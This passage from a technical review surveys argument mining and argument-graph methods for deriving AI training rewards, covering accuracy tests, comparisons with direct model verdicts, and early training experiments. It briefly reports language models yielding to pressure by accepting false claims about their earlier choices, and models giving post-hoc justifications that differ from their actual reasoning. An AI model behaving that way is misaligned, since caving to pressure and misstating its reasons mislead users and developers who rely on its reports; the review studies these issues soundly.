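Language models are not a safe substitute. Wu calmly told fifteen of them that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some seem to have relied on their earlier explanation to do so. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it had recorded its reasons, and 52% of the time when it had recorded only its choice. The typical model gave in 91% of the time when explicitly pressured to change its mind.

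Invented reasons mislead developers who want to know what the annotator values. They matter less to developers who want arguments to check, because "A's direct answer is dangerous" is true or false whatever led the annotator to write it. Insincerity is therefore a bigger problem for arguments about taste and values, which are harder to check.

Wu recommends having people state their criteria before they choose. Annotators could build an argument graph in the same order, listing the points for and against each reply before picking one. That would make it harder to invent reasons for a choice already made. But it could also change the choice, since people may talk themselves into preferring whichever reply is easier to defend in words.

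## Accuracy tests: turning text into an argument graph

Annotators who explain their choices usually write a sentence or two, and a semantics can't use that text until someone turns it into nodes and arrows. Argument mining is the attempt to do this automatically. Suppose the annotator in the warfarin example wrote, "B doesn't really answer the question, but a plain yes could be dangerous, and B does suggest something safer." Most readers could draw the graph from this comment. Software often finds the separate points but is much worse at working out which attacks which, and the verdict depends on those attacks.

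### The four stages

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, divide the job into four stages, as most researchers do:

1. Find the spans, meaning the stretches of text that state an argument. The comment above has three.
2. Classify each span, usually as a claim or as a premise that backs a claim up.
3. Detect which spans are linked, and in which direction.
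4. Label each link as attack or support.

The comment doesn't include the conclusion c, "B is the better reply". Missing conclusions are a problem for some mining software, but in preference data we can read the conclusion from the annotator's click.

Even a short text can have a complicated structure. Microtexts is a collection of brief argumentative texts with graphs drawn by hand, and *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) reproduces one about sorting rubbish. The writer admits that sorting is annoying, replies that Germany produces far too much rubbish, and concludes that Berliners should lead the way in waste separation. In the graph, the annoyance attacks the conclusion. The reply attacks the arrow from the annoyance to the conclusion, because it accepts that sorting is annoying but denies that this is a good enough reason not to do it. Argumentation theorists call this an undercut.

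By that standard, a2 in the warfarin graph is arguably an undercut too. "A's direct answer is dangerous" denies that evading the question counts against B, but not that B evades it. Careful annotators could correctly draw a2's arrow either to a1 or to the arrow from a1 to c, but a test that uses one graph as the answer key would mark the other wrong.

### How to read the scores

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines two measures. For links, precision $P$ is the share of the software's links that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct links that it found:

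$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The warfarin graph has three links. If software draws four and gets two right, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class such as attack counts as much as a common one.

In these tests, software is "correct" when it agrees with human annotators, who often disagree with each other. For *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026), twelve university students marked the structure of official Swiss voting brochures, which are published in four languages. Their task was easier because they were given the segments and the brochures print the arguments for and against each proposal in separate sections. Even so, agreement was only 0.55 on the type of each segment and 0.62 on its link and target, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All twelve agreed on about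 70% of the links finally labelled as support, but on only 52% of those labelled as attack.

A low score may therefore partly reflect a debatable answer key. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) rechecked 442 statements about abortion that GPT-5.2 and the original annotators had labelled differently. They considered 46% of them borderline. Their own annotator sided with the model on 87, which still left four-fifths of the disagreements as real mistakes by the model. Counting the 87 as correct would raise the model's accuracy from about 78% to 82%. This was a small check by one person, who didn't look for labels that the model and the original annotators both got wrong.

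### Mining raw text from start to finish

The hardest tests give the software only the text. *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (Das, Vaibhav and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small language model, Flan-T5-Large, to build the graph step by step. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) instead prompted OpenAI models in stages, without training them for the task. Both studies count a span as correct only if it exactly matches the one a human annotator marked.

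| System | Text | Spans | Span types | Links | Labelled links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Student essays | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Das and colleagues | Consumer comments | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Medical abstracts | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Student essays | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The scores fall from left to right because errors at each stage carry over to the next. A link counts only if the software found both of its ends. If it finds each span with a probability of 0.88, it will have both ends of only about 77% of the links before it tries to connect any spans.

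Of these texts, the consumer comments are probably the most like annotators' explanations. Members of the public wrote them to a US regulator about debt collection, and their reasoning is less orderly than a student essay's. The score for links in these comments is only 0.36.

Labelling the links hardly lowers the score on the essays, but this is weak evidence that attack is easy to tell from support, because only about one link in twenty is an attack. Software that called every link a support would be right about 95% of the time.

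The very low score of 0.004 for links mostly reflects the strict matching of spans. When Pirozelli and colleagues gave their system the spans marked by humans, its score for links rose from 0.21 to 0.52 on the medical abstracts and from 0.004 to 0.23 on the essays. They conclude that finding spans is the main bottleneck. They also present the 0.52 as an improvement of about 12 points on a system from 2022, but the comparison isn't fair because that system had to find its own spans.

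Exact matching is also stricter than training requires, since including the word "but" in a span doesn't affect the verdict. In a more lenient test, a person compared the system's graphs of 42 short textbook arguments with the textbook author's diagrams, ignoring small differences in wording. The system found the right main conclusion 92.5% of the time. It got about 81% of the links right, counting only arguments in which it had found at least two of the right components. These texts average about 330 characters, which is closer to the length of an annotator's comment. But Pirozelli and colleagues found that the graphs varied considerably when they reran the system. A reward computed from such graphs could therefore change between runs even if the answer and comment stayed the same.

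Finding arguments in informal writing is hard even for models trained on it. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 argumentation tasks from 33 datasets. GPT-4.1 did best on the mining tasks, with an average F1 of 0.60 when the prompt included a few examples. But without examples, it scored only 0.21 at picking out the argumentative spans in web discussions. The best model trained on those discussions, Mistral-22b, scored 0.27, and only 0.17 when Ajjour and colleagues trained it on all the other tasks instead. So a model trained on student essays probably wouldn't do well on annotators' comments. Someone would have to draw graphs for a sample of the comments first. Much stronger models than GPT-4.1 now exist and may need fewer of these graphs.

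### Linking spans that people have already marked

Other studies skip the first stage and test only whether software can connect arguments. These scores are higher, but the tasks differ a lot.

| Text | Model | Task | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microtexts | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | Label a sample of pairs | 0.81 |
| Microtexts | Claude Sonnet 4, five examples | Label a sample of pairs | 0.72 |
| Student essays | Gemini 2.5 models, no training | Label every pair in a paragraph | 0.59 |
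| Voting brochures | SwissBERT, fine-tuned | Name the target and the label | 0.48 |
| Voting brochures | GPT-5.4, no examples | Name the target and the label | 0.32 |

The best result comes from *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026). Its models read two spans from a Microtexts document and decided whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither. ModernBERT, which is much smaller than GPT-4.1, scored 0.79, so the task doesn't seem to need a very large model once there is training data. GPT-4.1 did almost as well on attacks (0.80) as on supports (0.81), though the test had only 49 attacks.

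However, a model with an F1 of 0.81 on this test could still produce a rather poor graph, because the test included as many linked pairs as unlinked ones, and real texts have far more unlinked pairs. A text with five arguments and four links has twenty ordered pairs, of which sixteen are unlinked. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 marked 17.5% of the unlinked pairs in the test as linked. At that rate, it would draw about three false links in such a text, along with about three of the four true ones, so nearly half of the links in its graph would be wrong.

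*From Argument Components to Graphs* tested a more realistic mixture: every pair of arguments in the same paragraph. One model first estimated the probability of each label. If it was less than 70% confident, two models argued for the two most likely labels and a third decided. These debates covered 14% of the pairs, correcting 84 labels and introducing 48 errors. When the models debated every pair, they corrected 249 labels and introduced 236 errors. Macro F1 fell from 0.585 to 0.561, apparently because a good debater can invent a plausible link between two sentences that have none.

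Even the best version scored 0.43 on attacks, and that figure is imprecise because the test had only 42 attacks. RoBERTa-large, an older model trained on the essays, scored 0.17 on attacks but had the best overall score when each class counted in proportion to its size. An argument graph needs attacks because only an attack can record that a2 answers a1. Developers should therefore check the score for attacks separately before trusting a high average.

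Choosing the right target was also hard in the voting brochures. GPT-5.4 got both the label and the target right for 43% of the segments whose type it had classified correctly. SwissBERT, a small model trained on the brochures, did so for 49%. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these tests, but it was given no examples, so careful prompting might improve its result.

Models do much better when they only have to identify which side a statement is on. GPT-5.2 was right 92% of the time on debate-website arguments that were all either for or against a thesis. On sentences about eight controversial topics, where "no argument" was a third option, its accuracy was 78%, compared with about 56% for always answering "no argument". This may be good enough for a developer who wants only a list of points for and against B, but the list wouldn't show that a2 is a reply to a1.

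### Common mistakes

The most common mistake Pietroń and colleagues found involves contrasts. Writers often concede a point and then make their main one after "but" or "although", and the models sometimes mistook the concession for the conclusion. In one example, the writer supports the Second Amendment but wants to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The open model gpt-oss-120b missed that this sentence favours regulation. The warfarin comment has the same form, and a model that gives too much weight to the comment's first clause would record the annotator as objecting to B.

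The models also reversed the writer's position in about 430 cases, often because the statement began with a word like "it" or "that" and they misjudged what the word referred to. Comments on pairs of answers are likely to contain many such words, as in "this one is safer".

Models also mistake neutral statements for arguments. On the death penalty, 43% of the mistakes were neutral statements classified as opposition. In a comment on the warfarin answers, a model could label a passing remark that B mentions a pharmacist as an argument for B. The graph would then list hedging as one of the annotator's reasons, which is the confusion it was supposed to remove.

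Surface wording can also mislead models. In about 1,290 cases, they made errors on arguments that contained words like "because" or "therefore", often because they relied on mentions of risks or bad consequences instead of the reasoning. The warfarin comment uses the negative word "dangerous" in an argument that favours B, so a model that treats negative words as a sign of attack could count the argument against B.

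In the Swiss brochures, people and models both had the most trouble telling claims from premises. Confusing the two is harmless here because the semantics described earlier don't use that distinction. Software can label a3 as either one, as long as it draws the arrow correctly.

### What a mistake does to the verdict

With the base scores used earlier, DF-QuAD gives c a final strength of 0.64. Suppose the software gets one link wrong, either by missing it or by confusing attack with support:

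| Link | c if the software misses it | c if it reverses the label |
|---|---|---|
| a2 attacks a1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| a3 supports c | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| a1 attacks c | 0.70 | 0.74 |

With a threshold of 0.5, four of the six mistakes change the verdict from B to A. Reversing a2's attack does the most damage because it turns the reply into extra support for the objection, which raises a1 from 0.12 to 0.92 and lowers c to 0.24. The two mistakes about a1's attack on c don't change the verdict because they only make B look better, but they would still matter if the developer used the strength itself as the reward.

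Other mistakes have little effect. If the software adds a false link in which a3 attacks a1, c rises only from 0.64 to 0.66. If it treats a2 as a direct point in favour of B, as a simple list of pros and cons would, c stays at 0.64. c is unchanged only because of these particular base scores, but the verdict would often be the same with others, since a2 helps B either way.

Larger graphs are more likely to contain a mistake. If a graph has five links and the software has an independent 0.8 probability of getting each one right, it gets all five right 33% of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). This is only an illustration, because an F1 of 0.8 is not a probability of 0.8 for each link, and mistakes are not independent, since one missed span loses every link attached to it. The calculation also leaves out false links. To draw the warfarin graph, the software has to judge all twelve ordered pairs,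 and at 0.8 each it would get them all right 7% of the time.

The verdict can also be right when the graph is wrong. Suppose that software gets each of the three warfarin links right 80% of the time, misses it 10% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time. All three links are then right 51% of the time, but the verdict is right about 69% of the time.

Developers can check mined graphs against preference data, which records the answer each annotator picked. If a graph favours A when the annotator chose B, it must contain a mining error, unsuitable base scores or reasons that don't support the choice. A developer could discard such graphs or send them to a person. In the example above, though, about a quarter of the graphs that passed this check would still contain a wrong link. They would favour the answer the annotator chose but misstate the annotator's reasons, which the graphs were meant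 to add to the preference data.

### Asking people for the structure

Developers could avoid most of this by asking annotators to enter the graph themselves. Annotators could type each reason into a separate box on a form, then mark which answer it favours and whether it replies to another reason. This would remove the need to find spans, and annotators know what "it" refers to in their own reasons and whether they meant a2 as a reply to a1.

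The Swiss brochures suggest that this takes some training. The students attended a one-hour workshop and received written feedback on their first batch of labels, but agreement between pairs of students on the links still ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. Conrad and colleagues could resolve these differences by taking a majority vote among the twelve students. A developer can't use a vote to settle an annotator's own reasons for choosing B, because the other annotators may have chosen it for different reasons.

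However, those students were interpreting other people's writing. Annotators who draw their own reasons know what they meant, but they may not understand the difference between an attack on c and an attack on a1. Agreement between annotators wouldn't measure their accuracy, since two people can have different reasons and both draw them correctly. A better test would have someone draw the graph and write an ordinary comment, then draw the graph again from the comment a week later. If the two graphs differed a lot, the arrows would be too unreliable to train on.

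Software could also draft the graph from a written comment and ask the annotator to correct it. Moving one arrow is quicker than drawing four boxes, and the corrections would provide training data for the mining software. But people may approve a draft without reading it closely. The annotators in Wu's experiment rarely noticed that their answer had been swapped, and a reversed arrow is probably easier to miss than a swapped answer. Developers could measure this by putting deliberate mistakes into some drafts and counting how many the annotators correct.

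## Comparison tests: deciding through a graph against deciding directly

Software that extracts a graph from an annotator's comment can misread the comment. A language model can avoid this by writing the arguments itself, and a program can then compute a verdict from them. Before developers use such verdicts as a reward, they need to know whether the verdicts are at least as accurate as the model's direct answers. Several studies compare the two without training a model. These studies use questions with known answers, such as whether a claim is true or who won a debate, so they don't directly test a judgement like "B is the better reply".

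### Argumentative LLMs

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method that most later work builds on. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, or declines if it finds no convincing argument. It then rates each argument from 0% to 100%, and DF-QuAD uses these ratings as base scores to compute the claim's final strength. The program labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5. A deeper version adds one argument for and one against each of the first two.

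The claim also needs a base score, which can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence that the claim is true. In the paper's opening example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. From a neutral start, DF-QuAD would give only 0.575, so the claim must have started at about 0.71, and most of its final score came from the model's initial confidence.

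Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on 500 claims from each of three sources: common misconceptions, general-knowledge questions that take several steps, and medical exams. Half the claims were true. Averaging their results over all the models and sources gives:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.4% |
| Stated confidence, no arguments | 65.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 68.1% |
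| Two arguments, neutral start | 60.4% |
| Six arguments, neutral start | 61.6% |
| Two arguments, start at stated confidence | 66.0% |
| Six arguments, start at stated confidence | 65.4% |

Freedman and colleagues describe their method as comparable to step-by-step reasoning. That is roughly true when the claim's starting score is the model's confidence in it, but the arguments then barely change accuracy. Two arguments raised it by 0.3 points over the confidence alone, and six lowered it by 0.3. When the claim started at a neutral score, so that the answer depended only on the arguments, accuracy was 5 or 6 points lower than with direct answers.

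Most of these models were small, but GPT-4o, the one larger model in the study, showed the same pattern. On the medical claims, it was right 85% of the time when it answered directly, at most 83% when it used arguments with a confident start, and at most 76% when it used arguments with a neutral start. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may be limited in how well they write and rate arguments unless they are fine-tuned for the task.

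### Predicting who won a debate

In November 2026, Han and colleagues published a broader comparison with newer models. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash debate transcripts from six datasets, with any mention of the result removed, and asked 2,186 questions about the outcomes. The transcripts include US Supreme Court hearings, Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, and online threads in which someone invites others to change their mind. An answer counts as correct if it matches what the judges, voters or audience decided, which may not be what the better arguments supported.

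In their own method, DeepSeek builds the graph by writing one argument from each speaker's point of view, for or against the proposed outcome. At the next level, it writes two more for each speaker, one supporting and one attacking an argument from the first level. It rates each argument's soundness and its relevance to its target separately, and a version of DF-QuAD combines the ratings. The claim's starting score is a probability from Perplexity Decider, a commercial model that returns scores for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

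| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argumentative LLMs, one level | 65.7% |
| Argumentative LLMs, two levels | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek, step-by-step reasoning | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider, direct answer | 77.0% |
| Speaker-based graph, one level | 78.3% |
| Speaker-based graph, two levels | 78.4% |

Part of the gap between the two graph methods arises because Han and colleagues ran the weaker version of Argumentative LLMs, which starts from neutral. But when their own graph also started from neutral and used one combined rating per argument, it scored 72.4%, still almost 8 points higher than Argumentative LLMs. Basing the arguments on what the speakers said therefore seems to help.

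The graph did better than direct answering only when a second, more accurate model supplied the claim's starting value, which gave 78.4% accuracy. Replacing only that value with a neutral one lowered accuracy to 74.8%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly. When DeepSeek supplied the starting value, the graph reached 75.3%, slightly below DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning and about a point below a majority vote over five DeepSeek answers. Combining two models can't fully explain the gain, because averaging their direct scores did worse than the graph.

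The graph answered 31 more questions correctly than Perplexity Decider did directly, a gain of 1.4 points. The reported percentages imply that 22 of those 31 were Supreme Court cases. On the Supreme Court cases, a majority vote of five DeepSeek answers scored 83.6%, compared with 81.0% for the graph. The graph's gain also came from questions on which Perplexity Decider's confidence was below 80%. At 80% or above, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. A developer might therefore do better to build a graph only when confidence in the direct answer is low.

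Adding the second level, the replies to arguments, raised the score by only 0.09 points, which is two questions. It did change the verdict in a debate about performance-enhancing drugs, where two rebuttals weakened the case against the side that won and moved the final strength from 0.49 to 0.53. But such cases were rare, or other cases cancelled them out. This result is disappointing for argument graphs, because replies like a2 distinguish a graph from a list of pros and cons.

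The fixed rule, DF-QuAD, did better than DeepSeek in one comparison. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the finished two-level graph, with all the ratings and the starting value, and asked it to decide. DeepSeek was right 75.1% of the time, while DF-QuAD got 78.4% from the same graph. DeepSeek could have scored 77.0% by repeating the starting value. So once a graph exists, it may be better to compute the verdict with a fixed rule than to ask a model to decide from the graph. However, DeepSeek ran without its extended reasoning mode throughout, and a model that reasons at length might do better both with the graph and without it.

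### Sorting out conflicting evidence

Graphs could be more useful in fact-checking, where the arguments are passages from real documents. ArgRAG is a method for this that needs no training. As *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) describes it, the program retrieves evidence, models the support and attack relations between the evidence and the claim, and computes final strengths. Han and colleagues tested it on three fact-checking datasets, along with a method of their own that uses Dung's grounded extension. With ten retrieved passages per question, the accuracies were:

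| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Direct answer from the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Grounded extension, every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Grounded extension, only where it rejects a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG did worse than a model given no passages. One likely reason is that ArgRAG gives every argument the same starting weight, 0.5, so a careless headline counts as much as a careful report. Adding ratings for the passages and their relations raised its score on AVeriTeC to 68.8%, still 9 points below the score for answering directly from the same passages.

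The method based on the grounded extension leaves the final decision to DeepSeek. DeepSeek first finds pairs of passages that contradict each other, and another model's credibility ratings determine which passage in each pair attacks the other. DeepSeek then answers the question given all the passages, their ratings, and a list of the passages in the grounded extension.

One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article below it attributed the tear to vomiting. The article was rated more credible than the headline (0.62 against 0.40), so it attacked the headline, and the grounded extension left the headline out. DeepSeek answered "yes" when given only the passages, and correctly answered "no" when also given this information.

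However, the grounded extension often contained every passage, so it gave no basis for trusting some over others. This happened for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 93.5% in DeepFact-Bench. Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses the graph only if the graph rejects at least one passage, and otherwise has DeepSeek answer from the passages as usual. The filter raised accuracy on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench, by up to 6.5 points on DeepFact-Bench with five passages. But they added it after analysing these same datasets, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

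On CONFACT, the filter lowered accuracy by about 2 points, to slightly below the score with no passages. This may be because the filter also withholds the credibility ratings whenever the graph rejects nothing. On this dataset, DeepSeek scored 78.2% with neither the ratings nor the list of accepted passages, 78.5% with the ratings alone, 76.7% with the list alone and 80.3% with both. The list alone may have lowered accuracy because it didn't show why the other passages were left out.

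### Whether models can apply the rules themselves

A separate program would be unnecessary if language models already weighed attacks and defences as the semantics do. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tested whether they do, using puzzles about witnesses. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and so on, and the model should believe a witness unless a credible witness says they are lying. A puzzle with three witnesses in a row has the same structure as the warfarin chain. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%; guessing would give about 50%.

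In one puzzle with branching accusations, Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, and Dan accuses Charlie. Nobody accuses Bob, so his accusation stands and Alice's claim should be rejected. GPT-4o followed only the longer branch, through Charlie to Dan, and accepted Alice's claim. It got the same puzzle right when the witnesses appeared in a different order. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 chains it attempted. It made 22 mistakes on 262 harder puzzles, each time accepting a witness it should have rejected.

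Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, asked models for the grounded extension of graphs with 6 to 25 arguments. GPT-4o got the whole extension right 54% of the time. Two much smaller models reached 95% and 97% after training on 60,000 worked examples, but dropped to 80% and 85% on graphs with more than 25 arguments. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. But a short program computes the extension correctly for every graph with very little compute, so there is little reason to leave this step to a model.

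Real debates are harder because the model must also work out who is answering whom. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* had four models read debates as plain text and rank the arguments by strength, then compared their rankings with the strengths QuAD computed from the full graph. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On short debates from an online encyclopedia, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.09 with a simple request to 0.42 when the prompt included three worked examples. On debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, some of them much longer, the best average was 0.26.

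Not all of these low scores reflect mistakes. The researchers gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so QuAD ranks arguments without considering their content. A model that correctly ranked a foolish argument low would lose points if nobody in the debate had attacked it.

### Agreement between judges

A reward should also not depend too much on which model computes it. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) had six models rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. When the models ranked them directly, the average agreement between two models ($\tau$) was only 0.34 for collections of separate arguments and 0.31 for back-and-forth debates. Each model then rated how strongly every argument attacks every other, and a fixed rule turned those ratings into a ranking. Under this rule, an argument loses strength when it is attacked and regains some when its attackers are attacked.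 Agreement rose to about 0.62 in both settings.

For example, models judging directly ranked one argument for requiring search warrants anywhere from 5th to 20th. With GRASP, it came 1st for five models and 2nd for the sixth. Clearer instructions did not have the same effect. When Misra and colleagues told the models to rank arguments by how well they withstood attack, agreement rose slightly for separate arguments, to 0.39, and fell to 0.06 for debates.

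Agreement doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, however, because a rule that ranked arguments alphabetically would also produce perfect agreement. Misra and colleagues say that GRASP doesn't measure truth or persuasiveness, and its scores barely correlate with how convincing people find the arguments. Some of the gain may come from combining many small judgements, whose errors partly cancel out. A collection of 40 arguments requires 1,560 ratings, which would be a lot of computation for a reward that a developer has to calculate for every answer.

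### "Faithful by construction"

Supporters of these methods often emphasize explanation over accuracy. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls explanations drawn from such graphs "faithful by construction". Freedman and colleagues contrast their graphs with a model's step-by-step reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

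This is correct as a description of the calculation. DF-QuAD derives the warfarin claim's score of 0.64 from the four base scores and three arrows, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. But the model writes and scores the arguments before the calculation starts, and those arguments and scores may not reflect why it favours an answer. A model that already preferred B for its cautious tone could write a2 about bleeding, give it 0.8 and never mention tone, so the graph would misrepresent the model's reasons even though it correctly explains the 0.64.

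Another gap is that the most accurate graphs, in both Freedman and colleagues' tests and the debate comparison, started from a model's direct opinion of the claim, for which the graph gives no reasons. Starting from a neutral value avoids this problem, but it lowered accuracy by several points.

There is some evidence that models justify their decisions with different arguments from those they used to reach them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) compared models' reasoning before they decided each of 200 moral dilemmas with their justification afterwards. For the eight models whose reasoning was readable, the main type of argument changed in roughly 20% to 42% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were the main type in about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications.

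Henselmans and colleagues used a single model to classify the arguments, so some of these changes may be classification errors. For two of the models, they had only summaries of the reasoning. They didn't test argument graphs, but a graph method requires the same kind of presentable argument, so it probably has the same problem.

### Correcting a single argument

People can correct a false argument whatever led the model to write it, so being able to contest a graph may matter more than the graph's faithfulness. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the program rejects a true claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user spots a fallacy in the argument and lowers its score to 0.5, and the program then accepts the claim. Telling a chatbot about the fallacy might also work, but this isn't guaranteed. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score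 of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. But it may leave the strength unchanged, so a valid correction can have no effect.

Correcting graphs one at a time would be impractical in training, where a developer may need rewards for millions of answers. Dejl and colleagues offer a more practical design called ArgEval, which they tested on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A model reads clinical guidelines once and builds a general graph for each treatment, with conditions that state which patients each argument applies to. For each patient, the program removes the arguments that don't apply and computes the treatment's strength from the rest. Any correction to the general graph carries over to later patients.

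The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. With the model gpt-oss-20b, one version of ArgEval matched those answers 80% of the time, compared with 88% when the model answered directly. The researchers then looked at one patient whose recommendations were wrong. They adjusted the scores of arguments about one dose of radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions that the program used to extract facts about surgery from patients' notes. Accuracy across all the patients rose to 88%.

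This result is promising, but the test made it easy for one correction to help many patients. The invented patients differed in only five characteristics, and a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, the case the program had misread. The system's designers also made the corrections. A wrong correction would spread just as widely, so someone would have to check each change against other cases before a model trained on the results.

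ArgEval also shows that a neutral start doesn't always reduce accuracy. With another model, Qwen3-30B, the best of eight versions started every treatment at 0.5 and matched the correct answers 88% of the time, compared with 86% for direct answers. Starting from the model's general opinion of a treatment made the results worse in every comparison, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient. But accuracy ranged from 63% to 88% across the eight versions, and a developer without an answer key would have had no easy way to choose among them.

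## Training experiments: rewards computed from arguments

A rule that usually gives the right verdict in a test can still make a bad reward, because training also reinforces answers that the rule scores highly by mistake. The comparison tests can't reveal this problem, since no model was trained on their verdicts. A few experiments have trained models on rewards computed from arguments. Each tests part of the argument-graph approach, but none trains a chatbot on a graph of annotators' reasons.

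### Paths through a maze

In 2022, Ward and colleagues used an argument graph to get more out of a small number of human preferences. Their agent had to find its way through a maze one unit wide, and their "arguments" were 100 random paths of 20 steps each. Two paths attacked each other if they were ever more than 0.2 units apart at the same step, which was true of 4,115 of the 4,950 pairs.

A person watched short videos of two conflicting paths and picked the better one, for 200 pairs. To infer preferences for other pairs, the method finds the preferred extensions of the graph. It ranks one extension above another if the person more often chose paths from the first over paths from the second. It then treats a path from a higher-ranked extension as better than a path from a lower-ranked one. This turned 100 human labels into 4,115 preferences, which trained a reward model through the usual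 Bradley-Terry formula.

The semantics adds very little here. All attacks are mutual, so if an outside path attacks a member of a conflict-free set, that member attacks it back. Every conflict-free set therefore defends itself, and a preferred extension is a conflict-free set that no further path can join. In this maze, such a set is a group of paths that all stay close together. If paths P and Q are close, R is far away, and the person prefers P to R, the method adds the preference "Q over R". A programmer could get the same result by copying each label to similar paths, without using arguments.

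| Human labels | Accuracy without graph | Accuracy with graph | Distance to goal without graph | Distance to goal with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.8% | 84.7% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Collected over repeated rounds | not reported | not reported | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Accuracy is the share of unseen preferences that the reward model predicts correctly, and the distances to the goal are those the agent reached after 15 minutes of training. With 100 labels, the graph raised accuracy by about 5 points. With 200, accuracy did not change, but the agent still ended up much closer to the goal. Ward and colleagues warn that distance is an imperfect measure, because an agent may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall. When they alternated between collecting labels and training the agent, the version with the graph did worse, which they call surprising.

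Any sensible way of spreading scarce labels over similar cases would probably produce a gain like the one seen with 100 labels. Ward and colleagues didn't compare their method with a simpler way of grouping paths, so the experiment can't show that argumentation helped. The person also didn't give any reasons for their preferences. If they preferred P because it avoided a dead end, the graph doesn't record that, and copying the preference to Q would be a mistake if Q is just within the 0.2 limit but runs into the dead end.

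### Patient records as evidence

Reasons play a larger part in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024), which uses the hospital records of 18,585 patients to train a policy to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. An ordinary reward depends mostly on whether the patient survived, but Sukovic and Radanovic also wanted treatments that a doctor could justify from the patient's record.

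To measure this, they had two small neural networks debate. One argues for the policy's treatment, and the other argues for the treatment a baseline policy would choose. They take turns pointing to facts in the record, such as a blood test result, until each has picked three of the 44 available. A judge network sees only those six facts and scores both treatments. The policy gains 5 points if the judge prefers its treatment and loses 5 if the judge prefers the baseline's. The full reward mixes this debate reward $r^d$ with the ordinary one $r^e$:

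$$r = (1 - \lambda)\, r^e + \lambda\, r^d$$

The debate has no effect on the reward when $\lambda = 0$ and provides all of it when $\lambda = 1$. Policies trained with some debate reward chose treatments the judge strongly preferred to the baseline's, with little loss in estimated survival. The survival estimates came from past records, since nobody used the policies to treat real patients. A judge given six facts did almost as well as one given the full record, although the policies trained with the full record gained an advantage as $\lambda$ rose.

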